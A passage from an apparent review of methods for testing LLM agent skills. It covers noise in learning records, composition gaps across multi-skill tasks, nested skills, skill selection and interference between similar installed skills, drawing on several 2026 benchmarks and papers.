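| Average | | +4.8 | +2.0 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

When learning was noisy, only 25 to 42 per cent of the average gain remained. Evidence noise did the most damage overall, but the most harmful type of noise for a given method depended on the model. With ACE, DeepSeek lost the most to evidence noise, while GPT-5.2 lost nothing to evidence noise and the most to record noise.

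SkillOpt kept about half of its gain on average, and the other two methods kept about a fifth. SkillOpt accepts an ordinary edit only if it raises the score on the selection tasks, while ACE accepts every update. That may explain some of the difference, but RethinkSkill also checks its updates and still lost most of its gain.

The smaller differences may be due to chance. Yu and colleagues describe RethinkSkill as learning only from a table of scores and the scorer's comments, which record noise leaves intact. Yet record noise reduced its gain by 4.8 points with DeepSeek and 2.2 with GPT-5.2, and the benchmark's logs list all 150 of RethinkSkill's spreadsheet learning inputs as altered. Either RethinkSkill uses more information than they describe, or losses of this size can arise by chance. Results on single benchmarks vary even more. With DeepSeek, for example, record noise raised SkillOpt's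 score on ContinualSkillBench from 52.1 to 64.2.

Evidence noise lowered average scores by 6.3 per cent when it was added during use and by 4.9 per cent when it was added during learning. The main results don't include agents without skills on the noisy tests, so the figure for use includes any drop that the noise would have caused even without skills. The figure for learning doesn't have this problem, because the test tasks stay the same.

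### From a bad record to a bad rule

A smaller gain may mean only that the agent learned less. A score below that of an agent with no skills is better evidence that it learned something harmful. On the spreadsheet tasks, DeepSeek solved 79.6 per cent without skills, but only about 74 per cent after learning through ACE with instruction or evidence noise. After record or binding noise, it still did slightly better than with no skills. The drop was larger for GPT-5.2 with SkillOpt, which scored 33.8 per cent after learning with instruction noise, compared with 45.0 without skills.

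Yu and colleagues traced some of these failures to particular rules. One ACE playbook, learned among distracting worksheets, included a rule against modifying any worksheet not named in the task. With this playbook, the agent calculated the right value on a clean task but left it in a side column instead of writing it into the main data. It solved the same task without skills and with a playbook learned under clean conditions.

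Binding noise, which matches attempts with the wrong results, led the learning method to invent explanations. In one case, an attempt succeeded, but the method received the result of another attempt that had failed. It made up a cause for the failure and used it to justify two changes to the playbook. Only 32 of the 150 results in that run belonged to the wrong attempt, and half of those made a success look like a failure.

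With record noise, the method's reflections tended to attribute problems to the damaged text. Garbled or truncated output came up in 63 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent after clean learning. Some of the resulting rules were warnings about unreliable tool output, which don't help with later spreadsheets.

These cases show how a fault can enter a skill, but a bad rule's presence in a failed run doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Testing that would require removing the rule and rerunning the task. Removing it permanently is harder, because the same sentence can contain both useful and harmful advice. The agent cited one such mixed rule on 75 of the 80 test tasks and solved 56 of them.

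A stable score can also be misleading. On one benchmark, three of four noisy ACE runs with GPT-5.2 ended with the original empty playbook, because no later version did better on the selection tasks. Their scores held up only because the playbook contained no learned rules that could lower them.

Learning under noise didn't prepare the agent for the same noise later. On spreadsheets with distracting material, ACE succeeded 70.0 per cent of the time with a playbook learned from equally noisy tasks and 78.8 per cent with one learned from clean tasks. The results were similar for distracting instructions. In one experiment, going from one pass over the learning tasks to three raised the clean-learning score from 85.0 to 90.0 but lowered the noisy-learning score from 76.3 to 73.8. With GPT-5.5, a stronger model, ACE's largest loss from noisy learning was 6.3 points, down from 15.8.

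### Testing and protecting a skill

A single rewording can contain an unlucky phrase, so a developer should test several. For a pagination skill, the developer could run the original and five rewordings several times each on the same tasks, alongside a no-skill control. If success varies more between wordings than between repeated runs of one wording, the agent depends on the phrasing. The average over the rewordings then better estimates how useful the skill will be after ordinary edits. Tool names and parameters should stay the same, or the test will also measure sensitivity to the interface.

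To test the learning method, a developer can save one batch of attempts, damage a copy of the records, and have the method write one skill from each set. The agent then attempts the same clean tasks with each skill. In RSE-Bench, the clean and noisy runs start to differ in other ways after the first update, because the agent attempts later tasks with different skills. Using one saved batch avoids this but can't show how errors build up over several rounds. The developer should also check that the damage reached the method's input and that the final skill isn't empty.

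Keeping a link from each rule to the attempts behind it also helps. *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) does this while teaching a weaker agent from a stronger one's attempts. When the weaker agent fails, a model compares its trajectory with the stronger agent's and proposes an edit to the skill library. The weaker agent then retries the task with the edit, and the edit can enter the library only if the agent succeeds. Before changing an existing rule, the model can look up the attempts that led to it.

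The reruns and the edit history both seem to matter, though Shi and colleagues evaluated each version of the system only once. Average success over five benchmarks was 66.8 per cent with the full system, 59.0 without the reruns and 58.7 without the edit history. In one case without the history, general advice to write executable code weakened an earlier rule for calculating tiered bonuses. The researchers didn't add noise to the records, so the system's resistance to corrupted experience is unknown.

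If a developer discovers that a batch of results was matched to the wrong attempts, these links show which rules to review. The reruns protect less, because each edit only has to work on the task that prompted it. The rule against modifying unnamed worksheets could pass its rerun and still cause failures on other tasks, so a developer should also rerun a few clean tasks that the agent could already solve.

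## Testing tasks that need several skills

A skill can pass all the earlier tests and still fail when a task also needs another skill. Suppose a user wants to know how many of a project's open issues carry each label, such as "bug" or "documentation". The agent needs the pagination skill to fetch the issues and a grouping skill to count them by label. To test composition, a researcher measures how often the agent succeeds with each skill alone and then how often it completes the whole task. To test the grouping skill alone, the researcher gives the agent a complete, correct list of issues.

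### The baseline for independent steps

Even if the skills combine perfectly, the agent will fail the whole task more often than either part, because both parts have to work. Suppose it fetches the issues correctly 80 per cent of the time and groups a correct list 70 per cent of the time. If the two steps are independent, it should complete the task 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of the time. If it actually completes 40 per cent, the composition gap is 16 percentage points. Comparing the 40 per cent with the success rate of either skill alone would exaggerate the gap.

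*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives two assumptions behind this calculation. The first is that each part is as likely to succeed in the combined task as it is alone. The second is that, within a run, success at one part does not change the chance of success at the other.

The size of the gap can help show which assumption has failed. Suppose the two parts fail as often as they do alone, in 20 and 30 per cent of runs, but not independently. If they never fail in the same run, 50 per cent of runs succeed. If their failures overlap as much as possible, 70 per cent succeed. A result of 40 per cent is below this range, so at least one part must be doing worse in combination than alone. A result of 60 per cent might mean only that the two parts tend to succeed in the same runs.

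Averages can also distort the baseline. Suppose the agent always succeeds at both steps on half the projects, while on the other half it fetches correctly 60 per cent of the time and groups correctly 40 per cent of the time. The averages are still 80 and 70 per cent, but if the steps are independent within each half, the expected success rate is 100 per cent on the easy projects and 24 per cent on the hard ones, an average of 62 per cent. Calculating the product for each task and then averaging the results is therefore safer.

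The researcher also needs the no-skill control to find out how much of the gap involves the skills. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Fetching alone | Grouping alone | Predicted together | Observed together | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without skills | 60% | 50% | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| With skills | 80% | 70% | 56% | 40% | 16 points |
| Skill gain | 20 points | 20 points | 26 points | 15 points | |

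Part of the gap arises because the agent has some trouble combining the steps even without skills. The other 11 points appear only when it uses skills, and they are the part of the expected gain from skills that the agent lost when it combined the steps.

### When the baseline is wrong

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the product with real results for 19 models. Its tasks use simulated web services and test seven abilities, including pagination. The agents had no stored skills. Each service has a series of subtasks, which agents attempt separately and in chains of up to 20. The table leaves out two services on which no model could solve most of the longest chains.

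| Subtasks in the chain | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| 20 | 41.4% | 74.4% |

The agents did far better on long chains than the product predicts. Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a model that completes a service's early subtasks usually completes its later ones, so successes cluster in the same runs. Second, the scorer checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that the result depends on. Successful runs on these 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 tool calls, so the agents were not doing 20 separate tasks. The product is a fair baseline only if the scorer checks every subtask.

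In 77 per cent of the failed runs on those chains, the agent left the service in the correct state but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Almost all of these failures came from two services, so the percentage may not apply to others. But a combined task can include work that none of the separate tests covers, such as reporting the result.

Success can also fall far below the product of the individual success rates when one step's output is an unusual starting point for the next. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated household robot in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*. When each skill started from a position taken from a human demonstration, the robot picked up objects in 28 of 29 trials and moved to the right place in 27 of 35. But it completed an average of 19.5 per cent of the planned steps when each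 skill started from wherever the previous one had left the robot.

For example, the robot may stop where it can see a can but can't reach it. The move counts as a success, but the grasping skill can't start. Rui and colleagues changed the check after each move to require that the object be within arm's reach. The robot then made 25 more attempts to get into position, and it completed the steps of a radio task it had previously failed. They scored the separate skills and the full tasks differently, so their figures can't give an exact composition gap.

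A software agent can have the same problem. The grouping skill may work on the tidy list used to test it but fail on a fetched list in which some issues have no label. A test can detect this only if one step needs the other's output. *CompoWorld* (2026), a system for generating training tasks, creates this dependence by ensuring that the input one service needs can come only from another service's reply. Some of its tasks also change a value after the agent has read it, so the agent has to read it again.

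### Combined tasks on the web

The composition test for web agents goes back to CompWoB, a benchmark that Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues introduced in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023). It has 50 tasks, each made by joining two to eight simple tasks from an older collection called MiniWoB. In one, the agent succeeds only if it ticks some checkboxes, enters a password and closes a dialog box.

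| Agents | Single tasks | Combined tasks | Combined tasks, instructions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Models fine-tuned on single tasks | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |

The best agent, a fine-tuned model called HTML-T5++, fell from 95.2 per cent success on single tasks to 61.5 per cent on CompWoB's combined tasks. These drops are larger than they would be if steps failed independently. With independent steps and a 94 per cent success rate on each, an agent would complete 88 per cent of two-step tasks and 61 per cent of eight-step tasks, and most CompWoB tasks have only two steps. The comparison is rough because the single-task averages include tasks that CompWoB doesn't use.

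Furuta and colleagues also calculated the product for each combined task and found a correlation of 0.69 with the agents' average success. The product can therefore help predict which combinations will be hardest, even when it overestimates how often agents succeed.

The prompted agents may have scored lower on combined tasks partly because their prompts contained worked examples of single tasks but none of combined ones. Scores also depended on the underlying model, as one prompting method scored 28.7 per cent on the combined tasks with GPT-3.5 and 56.0 per cent with GPT-4.

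Agents often skipped steps, such as clicking on a password field before typing in it. The reversed instructions required the same actions but listed later actions first, as in "Select 2ld1 and click Submit, after entering the password". One agent selected 2ld1 before entering the password, following the order of the words instead of their meaning.

*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 600 tasks, with 100 for each number of parts from three to eight.

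| Model | Three parts | Eight parts | Eight parts, if steps were independent | Eight parts, after dividing up the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 19% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 46% | 92% | 88% |

The independent-step figures assume that all parts are equally hard, which gives Qwen3-8B an expected rate of 0.85^(8/3) for eight parts. Both models fell well below this baseline, but came close to it when they first divided the page into smaller pieces and worked on each separately. This suggests that the crowded page caused much of the shortfall. However, the method also let the models try actions in a simulator and learn from those that worked, which may explain some of the improvement. Both models are small and well behind the current frontier.

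### Building skills from tools

The web benchmarks combine tasks but don't give agents a skill library. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can combine basic tools into skills and reuse them. The benchmark has 126 tasks in 21 families. In an easy task, an agent might have to write a report on three cat breeds, with three tool calls for each. Harder versions have more items and need more calls per item.

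The agent first solves part of a task with ordinary tool calls. It can then write those calls as a Python function, with the breed's name as a parameter, and save it as a skill. Four extra tools let the agent save, inspect, list and run skills. A program rejects code with syntax errors, returns details when a skill crashes, and flags a skill as low quality if more than half of its output fields are empty, unknown or zero.

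The table shows the results when agents could create skills as they worked. Token figures are averages in millions per task and cover only tasks the agent solved both with and without skills.

| Model | Success without skills | Success with skills | Tokens without skills | Tokens with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 96% | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 93% | 94% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
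| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 90% | 1.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 92% | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 86% | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60% | 69% | 1.04 | 0.53 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 44% | 44% | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Skills reduced token use for every model, and success rates rose most for models that started between 60 and 72 per cent. A skill saves tokens because its code passes results directly from one tool to the next, so the model doesn't have to read and copy them.

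But agents can also save tokens without reusing skills. On 48 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues also had agents write one-off scripts with the values fixed in the code. GPT-5.2 used 1.18 million tokens per task without skills, 0.26 million with saved skills and 0.06 million with one-off scripts. Its success rates were 94, 90 and 85 per cent, respectively. Skills also made Claude cheaper to run, but its success rate fell from 98 to 90 per cent, compared with 96 per cent with scripts.

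Chen and colleagues also tested agents at one level of difficulty with a fixed set of skills learned at another. Each agent's prompt included a summary of the skills, so the agent didn't have to find them.

| Model | Skills learned on | Tested on | Success without skills | Success with skills | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Easy | Hard | 95% | 100% | −19% |
| | Hard | Easy | 95% | 95% | −35% |
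| | Hard | Hard | 95% | 95% | −76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy | Hard | 76% | 90% | −41% |
| | Hard | Easy | 87% | 95% | −35% |
| | Hard | Hard | 76% | 100% | −42% |

The skills remained useful in both directions, although Gemini's rise from 76 to 90 per cent amounts to only three more tasks out of 21. The hard-to-hard rows don't measure transfer, because each family has just one hard task and the agent was repeating the task that had produced its skills. Claude saved 76 per cent of its tokens on these repeats but only 19 per cent when it used skills from easy tasks on hard ones, probably because a skill from an easy task covers only some of the calls that the hard version needs.

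### Why nested skills did worse

In the main experiment, a skill could call basic tools but not other skills. Chen and colleagues then let skills call other skills, which could in turn call more. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 90 to 79 per cent, below the 87 per cent it had achieved without skills, and its token use rose from 0.26 to 0.60 million. Claude still solved 96 per cent of the tasks, but its token use rose from 0.40 to 0.63 million.

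One failure occurred while a top-level skill was compiling an encyclopedia of dog breeds. A low-level skill fetched a rare breed's profile, which had no entry for temperament. The skill above it crashed when it tried to split the missing text into words, which stopped the top-level skill. The nested code had passed on the incomplete profile without the model reading it. With shallow skills, the agent would have seen the profile before deciding what to do next.

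Individual skill calls in the nested setup often succeeded 95 to 99 per cent of the time, but a task that needs many calls can still fail often. If a task needs 15 calls, each with an independent 97 per cent chance of success, and nothing catches the errors, all 15 will succeed only 63 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues add that a fault in an early skill can spread to every skill built on it, and that tracing the fault through several layers may take more effort than redoing the work with basic tools. An agent that nests skills should therefore test each one on incomplete inputs before building on it.

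### Choosing skills for a task

An agent has to choose skills before it can combine them. In *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called SkillComposer to predict which skills a task needs and in what order. The model takes as input the task and a short description of each of the 196 skills in a library, then selects skills one at a time until it produces a stop signal. Each selection depends on the task, the skills already selected and how closely a skill's description matches the task's wording. The agent then receives the full skills in the predicted order.

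Zhao and colleagues ran two agents on 75 SkillsBench tasks, with three attempts at each. The reference skills are the ones supplied with each task.

| Skills given to the agent | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| All 196 | 29.3% | 38.7% |
| Three most similar to the task | 44.0% | 41.8% |
| SkillComposer's choice | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Retrieved from the reference skills only | 44.0% | 42.2% |
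| All the reference skills | 51.1% | 48.4% |

Choosing a few skills worked much better than supplying the whole library. But SkillComposer beat simple retrieval by only three attempts out of 225 for GPT-5.2-Codex and five for Gemini, so its lead could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues say SkillComposer matches an upper bound, which they define as retrieval limited to the reference skills, but SkillComposer still scored 4 to 6 points below the full reference set.

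In a test on 65 real tasks that it hadn't seen in training, SkillComposer also picked exactly the reference set of skills for only 20 per cent of them. Its ordinary training data includes real SkillsBench tasks, and Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they removed these before the agent runs. If they didn't, the agent results may be too favourable.

Three cases show how the wrong number of skills can hurt:

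- **A missing skill.** For a car's cruise control, retrieval left out the skill for tuning the controller, and the agent passed one of three attempts. With that skill, which SkillComposer included, it passed all three. The reference set lacked it too and also led to one pass.
- **Too many skills.** To find a planet's orbital period, the agent passed every attempt with SkillComposer's three skills. The reference set added two more, and the agent failed every attempt after following a longer procedure.
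- **Stopping too soon.** For a mathematical proof, SkillComposer chose one skill and the agent passed two of three attempts. With three retrieved skills, it passed all three.

The reference set is therefore a useful comparison but not a true upper limit. Extra skills may also introduce conflicting instructions, which the next section covers.

The experiment provides no evidence about the order of skills. Swapping two correctly chosen skills would leave all five of the paper's measures of prediction quality unchanged, and none of the agent runs compared the same skills in different orders. A direct test would give the agent the reference skills in the right order, in a random order and in no stated order.

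### Separating selection, ordering and handover

A composition gap can come from three kinds of failure, which need different repairs.

| Failure | What happens | Example with the issue report |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The agent omits a skill it needs or uses one it doesn't | It never opens the pagination skill and groups only page 1 |
| Ordering | It has the right skills but uses them in the wrong order | It counts the labels before fetching the remaining pages |
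| Handover | It uses the right skills in the right order, but one can't use the other's output | The grouping skill crashes on an issue with no label |

Counting how often the agent invokes each skill can reveal selection failures. *Skill Roulette* (2026) describes a test that puts four tasks in one prompt and compares how often the agent invokes each skill with how often it does so when the task appears alone. The test varies the task order so that a skill doesn't seem neglected just because its task always comes last.

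An agent can also open the right skills and still fail. A low success rate, like those Nie and colleagues found on SkillEvolBench's composition tasks, doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. To find the cause, a researcher can remove one possible problem at a time. Here is how that might work for the issue report, again with invented figures.

| Version of the test | Success | Rise |
|---|---|---|
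| The agent chooses from the whole library | 40% | |
| Only the two necessary skills are available | 46% | 6 points |
| The prompt also gives the correct order | 48% | 2 points |
| The harness also tidies the fetched list before the grouping step | 55% | 7 points |

In this example, handover and selection account for most of the 16-point gap, and ordering matters little. The harness should tidy the list only if the agent has fetched all the issues. If it also replaced incomplete lists with correct ones, it would hide ordinary pagination failures, and success could rise to 70 per cent, the rate for grouping alone, even if handover caused no failures.

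Supplying the correct results of earlier steps is a good way to find where an agent gets stuck. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) did this with reasoning problems in *STaD*, revealing the answers to more of the early steps until a model could finish. In one problem, a model had to add up the eggs a woman used each day, subtract them from the total and multiply the remainder by a price. It failed when given only the sum but succeeded when also given the remainder, which suggests that it got stuck on the subtraction. When An and colleagues replaced the supplied answers with uninformative text, accuracy on problems that models had solved with this help fell from 100 to about 12 per cent, so the extra words alone didn't explain the improvement. They tested models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and no tools. To test an agent this way, a researcher would also have to set up the files and services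 as the completed steps should have left them.

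## Testing skills that are installed together

Even when a task needs only one skill, an agent's other installed skills can interfere. Suppose a team uses a pagination skill to count GitHub issues, and the skill requires the agent to record how many pages it fetched. A developer then installs a collection of GitHub skills, one of which also counts issues but has no such rule. The agent may now use the new skill, report the right number of issues and leave no record of the pages. A test that checks only the number of issues would give the same result whichever skill the agent used.

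### How one skill can weaken another

An agent usually chooses skills by their names and descriptions alone, so it can pick a similar skill instead of the right one. If it reads both, their instructions can also interfere with each other. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can happen.

| Interaction | Meaning | Example with two pagination skills |
|---|---|---|
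| Hard conflict | The agent can't follow both instructions | "Fetch one page at a time" and "Fetch all pages in parallel" |
| Soft conflict | The instructions pull in different directions | "Keep the report short" and "Explain every step" |
| Redundancy | The instructions repeat each other | Both explain, in different words, when to stop |

Huang and colleagues tested each kind on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming tasks. They generated skills from 12 coding practices, such as writing very concise code or checking every input, and left the model to reconcile the instructions. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

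| Instructions | Tasks solved | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| One skill | 82.3% | 88.7% |
| With soft conflicts | 77.6% | 81.6% |
| With redundancy | 75.8% | 80.2% |
| With hard conflicts | 71.6% | 74.5% |
| With all three | 63.1% | 65.4% |

Hard conflicts caused the largest loss of the three. The loss from redundancy is more surprising, because repeating an instruction doesn't change what the model has to do. Huang and colleagues attribute it to dilution, meaning that repetition gives the model more instructions to track. But they didn't test a single skill padded to the same length with unrelated text, so part of the loss may come from the longer prompt.

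### A test with three arms

Controlling for the extra text requires three versions of the test, or arms. In the first, the agent has only the installed skill. In the second, it also has an unrelated skill, and in the third, a similar skill replaces the unrelated one. The difference between the first two arms is how much performance drops when any skill is added. The difference between the last two is how much further it drops when the added skill does the same job as the installed one.

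In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this design with real skills. They first reconstructed which skills Claude Code would load in 20,947 public code repositories. They estimate that 23.5 per cent of installed skills are installed alongside another skill that does the same job, often because someone copied a whole collection into the project.

They then tested 312 pairs of similar skills in Claude Code with three models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. In 84 pairs, a real project had both skills installed. In the others, the second skill came from a different project, as if a user had added it. Each pair had one task, and the request described the job without naming a skill. The unrelated skill's description was about as long as the similar skill's, and it appeared on the same side of the installed skill in the list.

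### Measuring fidelity to a skill

Yan and colleagues measured task completion, but also how far the agent did what the installed skill asked. They call this fidelity, and it depends on the skill's core functions, which are requirements that meet three conditions:

- A competent model would usually not meet the requirement without the skill.
- The skill's text states it.
- Someone can check it in the agent's files, commands or final reply.

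Before any runs, GPT-6 Astra listed each skill's core functions and ranked them, mainly by how strongly the skill words them. Fidelity is the share of the top three functions relevant to the task that the agent fulfils. For example, if the pagination skill's top three are to record the page count, retry an empty page and send one request per second, an agent that does only the first two has a fidelity of 67 per cent. Scripts checked about a third of the functions, and GPT-6 Astra judged the rest without seeing the skills' names.

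In one pair, the original skill saved a handoff note and prohibited any change to the project's version history. When a similar skill was also installed, Haiku 4.5 used the added skill and committed the work to that history. It completed the task in both runs, but followed the prohibition only when the original skill was installed alone.

The table shows the changes from the first arm, in percentage points, and how often the agent used other skills or none.

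| Skills installed | Use of the installed skill | Its fidelity | Runs using only the other skill | Runs using neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed skill alone | | | | 30.3% |
| With an unrelated skill | −5.9 | −0.2 | 0.1% | 36.0% |
| With a similar skill | −19.9 | −2.6 | 12.1% | 38.0% |

The similar skill reduced use of the installed skill by 14 points more than the unrelated one did. Task completion rose by 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. There was little reason to expect a fall, because skills compete when they do the same job, and either one can then do it. Agents with only the installed skill completed 57.2 per cent of tasks, and agents with only the similar one completed 58.1 per cent.

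The drop in fidelity was much smaller than the drop in use. Agents fulfilled 57.3 per cent of the installed skill's main requirements when they had it alone and 46.3 per cent when they had only the similar skill. Even if the similar skill replaced the installed one in every run, fidelity would therefore fall by only about 11 points. The observed drop was larger for requirements that the similar skill didn't share, at 5.6 points.

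Those two percentages also suggest that agents meet many core requirements by themselves. The similar skills specified only 27 per cent of the requirements that applied, yet agents using them fulfilled nearly half of the core ones. Yan and colleagues didn't test agents without either skill, so they can't say how much of the measured fidelity came from the skill.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, deal with this problem by giving no credit unless the agent opens the skill. Their score for a run is

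Skill use = opened × (0.7 × share of required steps followed + 0.3 × share of prohibitions respected)

where "opened" is 1 or 0. An agent that opens the skill, follows half the steps and respects every prohibition scores 0.65. The best of 16 combinations of model and harness averaged 0.613 over 177 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in Claude Code, opened the right skill in only 32 per cent of its runs. Its averages imply that it still met about 37 per cent of the required steps in the other runs, which would have looked like partial fidelity without the rule about opening.

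### Where the agent makes its choice

About four fifths of the fidelity loss in the study by Yan and colleagues came from runs in which the agent never used the installed skill. In 97 per cent of the runs where the agent opened the similar skill first, it did so before changing any file. Of 113 runs in which the similar skill replaced the installed one, only one ended with a reply that named the skill the agent had used.

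The order of the skills in the list made almost no difference, but where they were installed did. When a personal skill and a project skill have the same name, Claude Code lists only the personal one, and use of the project skill fell by 35 points. A plugin skill with the same name is listed beside the project skill, with a prefix added to the plugin skill's name, and agents used the plugin skill in only 2.9 per cent of runs. Testers should therefore install both skills where real users would have them.

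Yan and colleagues also tried blocking the agent's first attempt to open the similar skill and telling it to use the installed one. The agent complied in 96 per cent of 179 cases. They also compared pairs of runs, one with the block and one without, in which the agent tried the similar skill first both times. Fidelity on the unshared requirements was 17.8 points higher with the block. This is good evidence that the choice of skill causes the loss, because the same model attempted the same task in both runs. Blocking works as a remedy only if someone has already decided which skill the agent should use.

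Yan and colleagues raised Claude Code's limit on the length of its skill list so that the model could see both descriptions. Under the default limit, 95.8 per cent of the lists for Opus 5 would have lost at least one of them. The size of the effect may differ for users who keep the default, although a smaller test in Codex, with three OpenAI models, found a similar drop in use of 18.2 points.

### When the agent reads both skills

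Blocking a skill also removes whatever was useful in it. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) tested whether a model can follow two skills at once. They put both skill files in the prompt, which removed the step of selecting a skill, and scored each output against both sets of rules.

The SkillClash benchmark has 16 pairs of skills for writing things such as commit messages, bug reports and database queries. Each skill has a worked example and six rules that a program can check.

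| Kind of rule | Number per skill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 1 | One skill starts the message with "feat:", the other with a ticket number |
| Shared | 1 | Both require a line saying whether the change was tested |
| Entangled | 1 | Each skill has its own closing line, and both fit only if the order is right |
| Exclusive | 3 | Only one skill asks for a line explaining why the change was made |

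Seven models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1, followed 93 to 99 per cent of a skill's rules when it was the only skill installed. Adding an unrelated skill changed nothing, but adding a similar one lowered the figure to 61 or 62 per cent for every model. Contradictory rules explain little of this drop, since a model that combined the two skills perfectly would still satisfy 11 of the 12 rules, or 92 per cent. A model that followed one skill completely and kept only the shared rule from the other would satisfy 7 of 12, or 58 per cent, which is close to the observed figure. In 45 to 78 per cent of outputs, the model followed all three exclusive rules of one skill and none of the other's, which Razmara and colleagues call takeover.

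The worked examples in the skill files caused most of the takeovers. Each example showed an output that followed only one skill, and the models tended to copy its format. When only one skill had an example, most takeovers were by that skill on five of the six models tested. When both files ended with the same example of an output that followed both skills, the takeover rate fell to between 1 and 15 per cent.

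To compare possible fixes, Razmara and colleagues named one skill as the primary, which should take precedence where the two skills contradict each other. A correct output then follows ten rules: all six from the primary skill, plus the three exclusive rules and one entangled rule from the other. An output that follows only the primary skill therefore scores about 60 per cent.

| What the model received | Achievable rules followed, range across models | Fully correct outputs, GPT-4.1 |
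|---|---|---|
| Both files | 58–60% | 1% |
| Both files, and which has priority | 62–71% | 0% |
| Both files, and an instruction to apply both | 69–89% | 21% |
| Both files, each with an example that follows both skills | 90–96% | 60% |
| One file listing all the rules, without examples | 66–90% | 30% |
| One file that the model merged itself | 71–95% | 57% |
| One file merged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 96–99% | 94% |

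Stating a priority did little, because most of the dropped rules didn't conflict with anything. Claude's merged file worked best, largely because it ended with an example that followed both skills. Adding that example to the plain list of rules raised the share of GPT-4.1's outputs that were fully correct from 30 to 89 per cent. Examples from weaker models often broke some of the rules, and those that did helped little or not at all.

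Takeover may be milder in practice. Razmara and colleagues wrote the skills themselves, and many of the rules concern the format of a short text. When they re-examined the runs by Yan and colleagues that used both skills, fidelity to the requirements found only in the first skill was only about 8 points lower than with that skill alone. The seven models Razmara and colleagues tested are also all older than the ones Yan and colleagues tested. Opus 5 often read both skills, and its fidelity didn't depend on which it opened first.

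### Reconciling skills before use

A merged file is harder to write when the skills are long and have no rule checkers. Huang and colleagues' method, SkillFusion, does the work in four steps:

1. A model splits each skill into single instructions and records what kind of instruction each is and when it applies.
2. A program picks out pairs of the same kind that can apply in the same situation. It also reconsiders other pairs if the first step was uncertain or their meanings are very similar.
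3. A model labels each pair as a hard conflict, a soft conflict, redundant or compatible, and a second call re-examines uncertain labels.
4. The model resolves each interaction. For a hard conflict, it states when each instruction applies or which has priority. For a soft conflict, it writes one instruction that respects both, and for redundancy it keeps the more complete version.

For example, one spreadsheet skill recommends a Python library called openpyxl, while another permits only Python's built-in tools. A skill that merges the two can tell the agent to use openpyxl to edit a workbook and the built-in tools to check its structure. A careless merge might leave out which task each tool is for and create a conflict between the two instructions.

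Huang and colleagues merged five public skills for each of three benchmarks, using either SkillFusion or a simpler method in which a model writes a merged skill, criticises it and revises it. SkillFusion solved 4.8 percentage points more of the spreadsheet tasks, 4.0 more on WebArena and 3.8 more on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. The 95 per cent intervals exclude zero, but they reflect only the variation between repeated runs with the same merged files. Merging the skills again could produce better or worse files. Merging with SkillFusion also cost 75 to 89 per cent more than with the simpler method, though each group of skills has to be merged only once.

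The public skills rarely contradicted each other outright. SkillFusion found 7 hard conflicts across the three groups, compared with 239 soft conflicts and 37 cases of redundancy. On SWE-bench, the best single skill for each task, chosen with hindsight, still worked better than the merged file.

Merging helped most when there were many instructions. With four generated skills on HumanEval+, increasing the number of instructions from 20 to 140 cut success from 70.6 to 27.9 per cent when the model received the skills unmerged. With SkillFusion's merged file, success fell only from 82.5 to 70.8 per cent.

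The method depends on labelling the pairs correctly. In a check against human labels, SkillFusion found 50 of 60 incompatible pairs and wrongly flagged 9 of 240 compatible ones. Razmara and colleagues found that a similar step-by-step merge beat a plain request to merge only when Claude Opus 5.5 did the merging. Claude labelled all 48 interacting pairs correctly, while the other seven models got between 2 and 39 right. A developer should therefore test a merged skill against the requirements of each original skill before using it.

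### Choosing from a large library

Merging isn't practical for thousands of skills, so the agent has to find the few it needs. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 public skills and tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks, making the choice of skills harder in stages. The table shows success rates and, in brackets, the skill gain in percentage points.

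| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% (+20.0) | 41.2% (+20.7) |
| The task's own skills, with the choice left to the agent | 51.2% (+15.8) | 31.6% (+11.1) |
| The same, with distracting skills added | 43.5% (+8.1) | 33.7% (+13.2) |
| Five that the agent finds in the full collection | 40.1% (+4.7) | 26.7% (+6.2) |
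| The same, without the task's own skills in the collection | 38.4% (+3.0) | 19.7% (−0.8) |
| None | 35.4% | 20.5% |

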